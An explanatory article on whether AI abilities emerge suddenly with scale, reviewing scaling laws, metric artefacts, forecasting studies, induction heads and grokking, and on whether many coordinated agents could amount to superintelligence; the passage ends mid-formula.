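# Sudden abilities in larger AI models, and superhuman intelligence from many coordinated agents

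## The two questions and the terms they need

Over the past decade, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems largely by using more computing power. This raises two questions about what more computing power can achieve. The first is whether new abilities appear abruptly and unpredictably as AI models grow. The second is whether many copies of a model, working together and exchanging messages, could outperform the best human organisations even if nobody built a much larger model.

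GPT-3, a family of language models from the company OpenAI, showed an abrupt gain in ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that the second-largest model solved fewer than one in ten three-digit additions, while the largest, about thirteen times bigger, solved 80 per cent. The clearest example for groups of agents dates from September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The group settled it about 88 hours after the first agents started.

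Neither example is enough to answer its question. The GPT-3 family has no model between the two sizes, so the rise could have been steep but steady. OpenAI's agents ran on a new model that was significantly more capable than the company's GPT-6 Astra, so the result alone does not show how much the number of agents contributed.

### Models, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that averages about 0.7 of a word for GPT-3. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers; the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a computer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of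 the tokens that actually came next.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six per parameter for each token of training text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 3.1 × 10²³ operations for the largest GPT-3, which implies about 300 billion tokens. Scale can therefore mean parameters, data or compute, and these don't always increase together. DeepMind's Chinchilla performed better than the company's earlier Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, but took similar compute to train because it was trained on more text.

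Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts tokens, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one tenth the loss would be 2.30.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss, or some other measure, changes with scale. The most widely used one is

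L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, a and b to the results of smaller training runs. E is a floor: text is never fully predictable, so some loss remains however large the model. If a developer splits a compute budget between parameters and data in the best way, the loss above the floor shrinks as compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). Suppose a and b were both 0.3, a round figure for illustration. Ten times the compute would then remove about 29 per cent of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove 29 per cent of what was left.

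Such laws have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they describe well-trained models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. They found no reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, which suggests that some surprises at larger scale may occur because the small models in the comparison were badly tuned.

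A loss curve doesn't measure any particular ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the tokens that complete a sum are a tiny fraction of that text, so a model could learn to add while its loss barely changed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how, as models grow, scores on some tasks climb steadily, others level off and a few get worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear law in only 39 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining cases may follow a curve of another shape.

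A law for pretraining loss also does not cover the later stages of training, in which developers train models on curated examples and on tasks with rewards. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), these stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute.

### What "emergent" can mean

Researchers often call an ability emergent when it seems to arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues give the usual definition, which is an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that on a graph the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs. This combines a claim about the shape of a curve with a claim about forecasting. The word "emergent", which has a long history in physics, also suggests that the large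 model works in a new way inside.

Boiling water shows that some of these claims can hold without the others. Its density drops abruptly, but anyone with a table of boiling points can predict when, and the change is only one of degree. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) points out that a liquid can become a gas along a path of temperatures and pressures on which every property changes smoothly. Glasses, by contrast, acquire a new character without any abrupt change.

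Evidence that an ability appears sharply should come from models at closely spaced sizes, with several training runs at each size, and the jump should remain when the scoring method changes. The scoring method matters because most tests are pass or fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the test reports only whether that score has passed a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score rises smoothly. Spacing matters too. Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which are too far apart to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

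Showing that an ability was unpredictable takes different evidence, ideally a failed forecast that someone wrote down before training the large model, using a method with a good record on other tasks. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei concedes that a series of models spaced closely enough might show smooth improvement. But a forecaster who has only flat scores from small models still can't tell from them that a rise is coming. Wei writes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

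But whether a forecast fails depends partly on the forecaster, so an ability can become predictable without any change in the models. McKenzie lists discontinuity among the objective features of a system and unpredictability among the subjective ones, and the distinction also applies to AI. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the usual fitted curve with a small neural network that also uses the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44 per cent better than the standard method.

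The claim about mechanism is the hardest to establish. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve the word "emergence" for it. Their example is fluid dynamics, which uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, to predict how water flows without tracking individual molecules. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a compact internal procedure, say for adding and carrying digits, that explains the answers without referring to billions of separate parameters. On this view, neither a smooth nor an abrupt change in scores is enough to show whether an ability is emergent.

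GPT-3's mistakes hint at such a procedure. The model often forgot to carry a 1, and a search of its training text turned up only 17 of 2,000 test additions. This is good evidence against rote memory, but it reveals little about what happens inside the model. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) propose a stricter test, in which researchers find a small circuit whose formation tracks the ability, intervene on it to see whether the behaviour changes, and check that the circuit explains the behaviour without the rest of the network's details. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way. Some newer work comes close. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that intervening on a few attention heads, the components through which a model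 draws on earlier tokens, brought out abilities before they would have arisen naturally.

For someone preparing for a dangerous ability, the forecast matters most, because a sharp rise with a known date is easier to handle than a gradual one that nobody is measuring.

### Bigger models, longer thinking, more agents

A developer with more computing power can train a larger model, or train one for longer on more data. The developer pays for this training before anyone uses the model, and it improves every later answer. But larger models also cost more to run for every token they produce.

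The developer can instead have an existing model write more before it answers, including intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts. This "thinking" uses inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training. Training and inference compete for compute to some extent, and Genewein and colleagues expect model sizes to grow more slowly because long thinking takes a lot of compute in a very large model.

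Running more agents also uses inference compute. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or looking something up, reads the result and chooses again. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that work on one task and exchange messages or results. Often one of them, the orchestrator, divides the work, assigns the parts, and checks or combines the results.

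One agent could write a million tokens in sequence, with each step able to build on everything before it. For the same total, a hundred agents could write 10,000 tokens each at the same time. The hundred would finish far sooner, but they would use some of their tokens on messages to each other, and a chain of reasoning in which every step needs the previous one is hard to divide. Genewein and colleagues think it is unsettled whether adding agents uses compute more or less efficiently than enlarging the model, and for which kinds of problem.

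Many agents produce many candidate answers, and most of them may be wrong. A verifier is a procedure that reliably separates correct answers from wrong ones. It may be a set of tests for a program, or Lean for mathematics. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and OpenAI used it for the Navier–Stokes result. In fields without a verifier, such as business strategy, somebody has to judge the answers, and adding agents gives that person more to read.

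A fair comparison also needs a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent with the same task, tools and total budget as the group. If a hundred agents solve a problem that one agent failed to solve, but use a hundred times as many tokens, the extra tokens may be the whole explanation. The Navier–Stokes run combined long thinking, many agents and further training, since OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

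### AGI, ASI and collective superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set that level at the median human. Today's models already exceed people at many things but lack the required breadth, so the first AGI would be superhuman in many respects from the start.

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. This excludes narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which surpassed human players at the board game Go but does nothing else. To illustrate the threshold, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology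 so that they can't build an ASI themselves.

A 2024 scale of AGI levels by Morris and colleagues instead compares its highest level with individual experts. A standard based on organisations already includes what people gain by dividing work and pooling knowledge, so a single AI that outperforms every individual expert might still not meet it. A large group of AIs can also qualify as an ASI under that standard even if none of its members would alone.

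A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A single great mathematical result does not meet this definition. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more instances of a model does not make each instance more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, human-level instances would amount to a step from AGI to ASI. That conclusion assumes that the instances can be organised well, which they treat as a separate, open problem.

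### Where the two questions meet

Running more copies of a model helps only if a single copy can succeed at least rarely. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is zero, this chance is zero for every k.

As a simple example, Berti and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters have accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent respectively on three-digit addition. With twenty independent attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out any correct answer, the 13-billion model would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. If running costs are proportional to parameters, those twenty attempts would cost about one and a half times as much as a single attempt by the largest model. The 6-billion model would need about 160 attempts to do as well, which would cost more than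 five times as much as that single attempt.

The attempts may not be independent. An accuracy of 8 per cent might mean that the model has a small chance of solving any given sum, but it might also mean that it always solves the same 8 per cent of sums and never the others, in which case more copies add nothing. Dividing a task among agents can help, because each needs to manage only its own part, but the condition then applies to the parts, and to splitting the task and combining the results. If single models pass quickly from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, groups of them could become useful just as quickly, and well before any one copy is reliable.

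## Test scores across models of different sizes

The argument over sudden abilities began with test scores. In 2022 Wei and colleagues gathered results for five families of language models and plotted each model's score against the compute used to train it. The models date from 2020 to 2022 and are now obsolete, but much of the later dispute is about how to interpret these graphs.

### The curves of 2022

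The model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompts, which give a few solved examples followed by a new question. The parameters stay fixed, so the model must learn the task from the prompt alone. Wei and colleagues showed eight graphs in which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose.

One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² training operations. LaMDA models did not improve much until they reached 68 billion parameters, or about 10²³ operations. LaMDA therefore needed about five times as much compute, so the threshold depends on how the developer builds and trains the model as well as on the task.

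Another graph showed scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. But Gopher has no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, a gap of about 43 times in compute, and the gap between Chinchilla's two largest models is about 66 times, so almost any rising curve could fit between these points.

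On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. PaLM beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Wei and colleagues also counted techniques that help only large models as emergent abilities. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at about the same 10²³ operations.

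Four of the eight graphs came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its creators wanted a number for how abrupt a gain was. According to Berti and colleagues, they proposed two indicators, "linearity" for steady improvement and "breakthroughness" for sudden improvement. A later critique quotes a BIG-Bench formula for abrupt gains:

abruptness = s × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring sizes)

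Here s is +1 if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score, and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. Suppose seven models of increasing size score 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 50. The typical change between neighbours is 1 and the range is 49, so the abruptness is 49. If the seven scores instead rise steadily from 2 to 50 in steps of 8, the abruptness is 6.

The formula works only with many model sizes. With three, as in the PaLM family, it can give a steady climb a higher value than a sudden jump. Scores of 0, 24 and 48 give an abruptness of 2, while scores of 0, 0 and 48 give 1.4.

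Wei and colleagues relied on judgement instead. Two of them went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks and agreed on which ones showed a jump. No type of task clearly stood out. Arithmetic, where researchers had first noticed the effect, had a relatively low share of jumps, while analogies and word senses had high shares. Some tasks were also very small. The logical arguments task, which they counted as emergent for LaMDA, has only 32 questions, so a model that guesses between two options would typically score about nine percentage points above or below 50 per cent by chance.

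### How smooth progress can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. More than 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Exact String Match gives a model 1 point if its whole answer matches the target, and Multiple Choice Grade gives 1 point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Both give 0 otherwise.

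Their argument starts from a smooth scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of the number of parameters. The probability p of getting one token right is e raised to the power of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p^k. For an answer of 20 tokens:

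| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As the model improves, the middle column falls steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is false, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

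The number of questions on the test also matters. A model that gets each token right 60 per cent of the time will get a whole 20-token answer right about once in 27,000 attempts. It will almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions, and a reader will conclude that it can't do the task. If researchers also test only a few large models, the graph won't show the gradual part of the improvement.

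The GPT-3 addition scores from the previous section (1, 8 and 80 per cent at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) allow a rough check of this account. If whole answers are right with probability p^k, the negative logarithm of accuracy is the loss summed over the answer, which is about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. This loss fell by a factor of 1.8 when the parameters grew by a factor of 1.9, and then by a factor of 11 when they grew by a factor of 13. A smooth power law with an exponent of about 0.9 passes close to all three points, so the scores don't require a sudden change between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

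But an exponent of 0.9 is steep. With 0.3, the round figure used earlier to illustrate overall loss, the largest model would have reached only about 31 per cent. The scoring can explain why the curve looks like a jump, but the model still got better at sums much faster than an exponent of 0.3 for average text would suggest. Three rounded scores are weak evidence, and other curves would fit them too.

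### Rescoring the old results

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by running models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As models got larger, performance on longer answers jumped when scored by exact accuracy, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, which counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k implies.

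This is good evidence that models had some ability even when they scored zero, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth at every scale. OpenAI offered access to only four models, and the largest two, at 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, differ by a factor of 26. A sudden change between those sizes could go undetected under any metric.

In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench as a whole. They reasoned that if abilities really appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under every reasonable metric. By the abruptness formula, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps did not appear in the other scores, so the share found under the two all-or-nothing metrics is probably not just a result of how many tasks use them.

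Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped at larger model sizes and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The jumps disappeared, but Du and colleagues later disputed this result.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the same networks. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a set counted as correct only if every character in it was classified correctly. This proves that a metric can create a jump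 where the underlying progress is smooth, but not that this happened in any particular language task.

Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones are probably artefacts. They also warn about selection, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and some of the roughly 90,000 combinations will look like jumps by chance.

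### What changes when scoring gives partial credit

Wei replied that people often want an answer that is entirely correct. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of no use to the person asking. The same holds for a program that must run or a proof that must be valid. This reply is strong on the practical question, since a user who needs 20 correct tokens in a row does get the success rates in the right-hand column of the table, but it does not challenge Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the curve.

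Wei and colleagues had found part of the same pattern a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers fell with scale while its accuracy stayed near chance. But on one of them, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve itself had a large kink. Scores on three tasks that required written answers also jumped under BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for sequences of words shared with a reference answer.

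Schaeffer and colleagues answer that last point by arguing that metrics that give partial credit don't always give it in proportion to how much of the output is correct. In their simulations, BLEU and one version of ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 per cent, so these metrics can themselves create jumps in scores. The kink in the loss is harder to explain this way.

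Wei also points to chain-of-thought prompting, which makes small models worse and large ones much better. The metric is the same with and without the technique, so the choice of metric doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Still, the reversal doesn't require a sudden jump in either method's scores, because two smooth curves can cross at a particular model size.

The best evidence that some flat stretches are real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy of each roughly every 43 billion tokens, which gave dozens of closely spaced points per model. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

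Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exams called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 per cent for the correct next token.

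Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold did not change. They did not run this check on the word problems, where the p^k argument applies most directly.

Du and colleagues also explain how the Brier score, where lower is better, can mislead. On a test with four options, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Moving from the first to the second looks like great progress, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest model beat this kind of baseline in the LaMDA test, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised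 the scores.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used a different family of models and also found that the threshold on MMLU remained under a continuous metric. The same was true of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. So the scoring explanation works well for long exact answers but doesn't cover all multiple-choice tests.

Du and colleagues, however, found that scores start to rise once loss falls to 2.2 and then climb gradually. The 2.2 figure depends on the training text and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models. The evidence for it comes from three long training runs. The team's 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four tests, which is consistent with a threshold but can't confirm where it lies.

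Lu and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that in-context learning, a model's general ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, explains many cases. If they are right, dozens of apparent jumps might reflect a single skill that larger models use across tasks. That would fit the BIG-Bench graphs, which came from tests where every prompt contained two solved examples.

The tests that Du and colleagues ran allow a partial check of whether learning from examples in the prompt explains the thresholds. All four tests with a threshold used such examples, as Lu and colleagues would expect, but so did four of the eight tests without one, including a reading test with a format like MMLU's. So learning from examples can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, because the four tests with a threshold need specialist knowledge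 or several steps of reasoning.

### Forecasting a score before training the model

A continuous metric is most useful if it lets someone predict the score that matters. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that such metrics could predict scores on exact-match or multiple-choice tests. Two studies from 2024 looked at why such forecasts are hard and how far ahead they can reach.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a predictable quantity turns into an unpredictable one. They examined individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five model families. They began with the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On one science benchmark, this log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with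 training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions.

They next divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, a step towards identifying the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to 40 per cent, and fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

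Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who knows only that the correct answer will have a probability of 0.4 therefore can't tell whether the model will get the question right. The errors don't cancel out over many questions either, because each result depends on whether any wrong option on that question has a higher probability than the correct one.

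As models grow, the correct and incorrect options tend to gain probability together. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA, where the log probabilities of right and wrong options moved together until about the size where accuracy rose, then separated. A model plausibly learns what an answer to this kind of question looks like before it learns which answer is right. That would produce a real flat stretch in test scores while the loss kept improving, as Du and colleagues observed.

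The 2023 critique recommended continuous metrics for forecasting and gave the Brier score as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Forecasters would need to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. It is unclear whether they can, since the probabilities of wrong options vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

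Snell and colleagues asked whether someone whose models all score at chance on a task can predict when a better model will start to succeed. They fine-tuned models that failed at a task, meaning that they trained them further on examples of it. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, that is, at an earlier and weaker stage, and more examples moved the starting point earlier still.

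They described each set of scores as flat down to some loss E and then rising in a straight line as the loss falls further. They fitted a formula for how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated the constants k, α and C from the data. To forecast an ordinary model, they reduced D to the few examples in a prompt and used the formula to find E. They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss.

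They then withheld the better-trained copies to see how early a forecast could work. On MMLU, the forecast worked using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test, and only 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

These forecasts start from flat scores, which Wei had doubted was possible, but they only reach models with about four times the compute. PaLM's step from 62 to 540 billion parameters, which brought success on Word in Context, increased compute almost ninefold, and GPT-3's last step increased it about fourteenfold. A forecaster limited to a fourfold increase could not have predicted the larger model's performance from the smaller one. For tasks on which smaller models already have some success, OpenAI has predicted performance at a thousand times the compute.

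Snell and colleagues also knew in advance that larger models would succeed at all four tasks. They made one forecast without knowing the answer, for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. All three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved fewer than 0.2 per cent of them. The formula put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model of that size existed to test the forecast. The gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters is only about 0.15 in loss, so at that scale an error of 0.1 in loss could change the predicted size by a large factor.

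The fine-tuning result is also relevant to Lu and colleagues' argument. If a few hundred examples and some extra training are enough for a weaker model to succeed, then part of what a larger model gains may be the ability to succeed with only the few examples in a prompt. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or helps it develop a new one sooner.

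Both approaches assume that the relationship between loss and test scores stays the same. Lourie and colleagues, whose 2025 reanalysis found a predictable trend on 18 of 46 tasks, show that it can easily change. Loss depends on the text researchers use to measure it, and that choice can reverse a conclusion. When Lourie's team measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama reached good scores on a conversation test sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, but when the team measured loss on computer code, the C4 models reached good scores sooner.

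The same task can also produce different curves in different laboratories. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared ten tasks and found different trends on at least three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as models improved in one project but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On another test, one project saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some irregular scaling therefore results from how people run the test, and better practice might remove it.

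Work from 2026 has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, relies on a 2025 finding, consistent with Du and colleagues, that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same abilities, even when their settings and designs differ. Researchers can therefore predict that two models will be equally capable without knowing what either can do. But Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound when the loss of a much larger model is predicted from very small ones, and they accept that better metrics reduce irregular scores but don't eliminate them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* improved forecasts by using losses on individual tokens, which supports the view that average loss leaves out information forecasters need.

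### What a few model sizes can show

The 2022 graphs clearly show that, with the prompts researchers used, certain models failed at certain tasks and larger ones succeeded. It is harder to infer from the graphs why this happened, what limits the models have, or how future models will perform.

Chance-level scores from three or four models are weak evidence that models cannot gain an ability. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which reads text in only one direction, or the way they had trained it. They proposed building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM later succeeded on the test with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

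Factors other than size also affect whether a model succeeds. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, did not, even though the PaLM model used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data, including more computer code and more languages, may explain this, along with details such as how the model splits up numbers. Nobody has separated these causes, because doing so would mean training many large models. A threshold measured in parameters therefore applies only to one model family at one time. A dangerous ability can appear in a model that was thought too small to have it if the developer changes the training data.

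Badly tuned small models can also make scores seem to rise more steeply with model size than they really do. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that at 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen training settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

Scores can't show what changed inside a model. If scores bend at a particular loss, a new procedure may have formed, or an old one may have become reliable enough to affect the answers. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that the debates about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning overlook these internal changes. He believes the abilities are genuinely emergent, in the sense used in physics and biology. To check this, researchers have to train models small enough to watch while an ability forms.

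## Why an ability can appear suddenly: theories and small-model experiments

Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times, change one thing between runs and examine how the finished model works internally. None of that is practical with the largest models. Many of these experiments follow one model through its training, so "sudden" describes an ability that appears abruptly as the model processes more data. The 2022 graphs compared finished models of different sizes. The two kinds of jump are related because training data is part of scale, but a jump during training doesn't imply a jump between sizes.

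### A circuit that forms early in training

The best-understood sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

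The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the position just after it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find the token B that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token A, and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, even in random sequences, but it can also mislead the model. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", and models with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

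Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much each one gained from context, by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. The overall loss curve also has a visible bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster.

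One-layer models never made this gain, as expected if it depends on two heads working in sequence. The researchers then changed the design so that each position automatically carried information about the token before it. With this change, one-layer models made the gain and deeper models made it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, the models lost much of the gain, and the simplest ones lost almost all of it.

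The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each model to track changes during training. Another mechanism could have formed at the same time. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later removal experiment on artificial sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

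The way a test is scored can't explain this change, because the change also shows up in the loss. But the change does little to explain jumps between model sizes, since by Olsson's measure, models of very different sizes gained about the same amount at about the same point in training. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so even its smaller versions had probably formed induction heads long before training ended. If learning from examples in the prompt explains the 2022 graphs, as Lu and colleagues argue, the larger models must have had something more than induction heads.

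### Gradual progress behind a flat score

A test score can also stay flat for a long time while a model changes inside. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a model with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock. They gave the model each number as an unrelated symbol and trained it on half of all possible division problems. Within 1,000 training steps it answered almost all of those correctly. It made very little progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

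The delay depended on the amount of data. On a similar task, removing one percentage point of the problems from training increased the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent when the training share was 25 to 30 per cent. With plentiful data, scores on training problems and unseen problems rose more closely together.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what such a network was doing. The network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

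The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. To score each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

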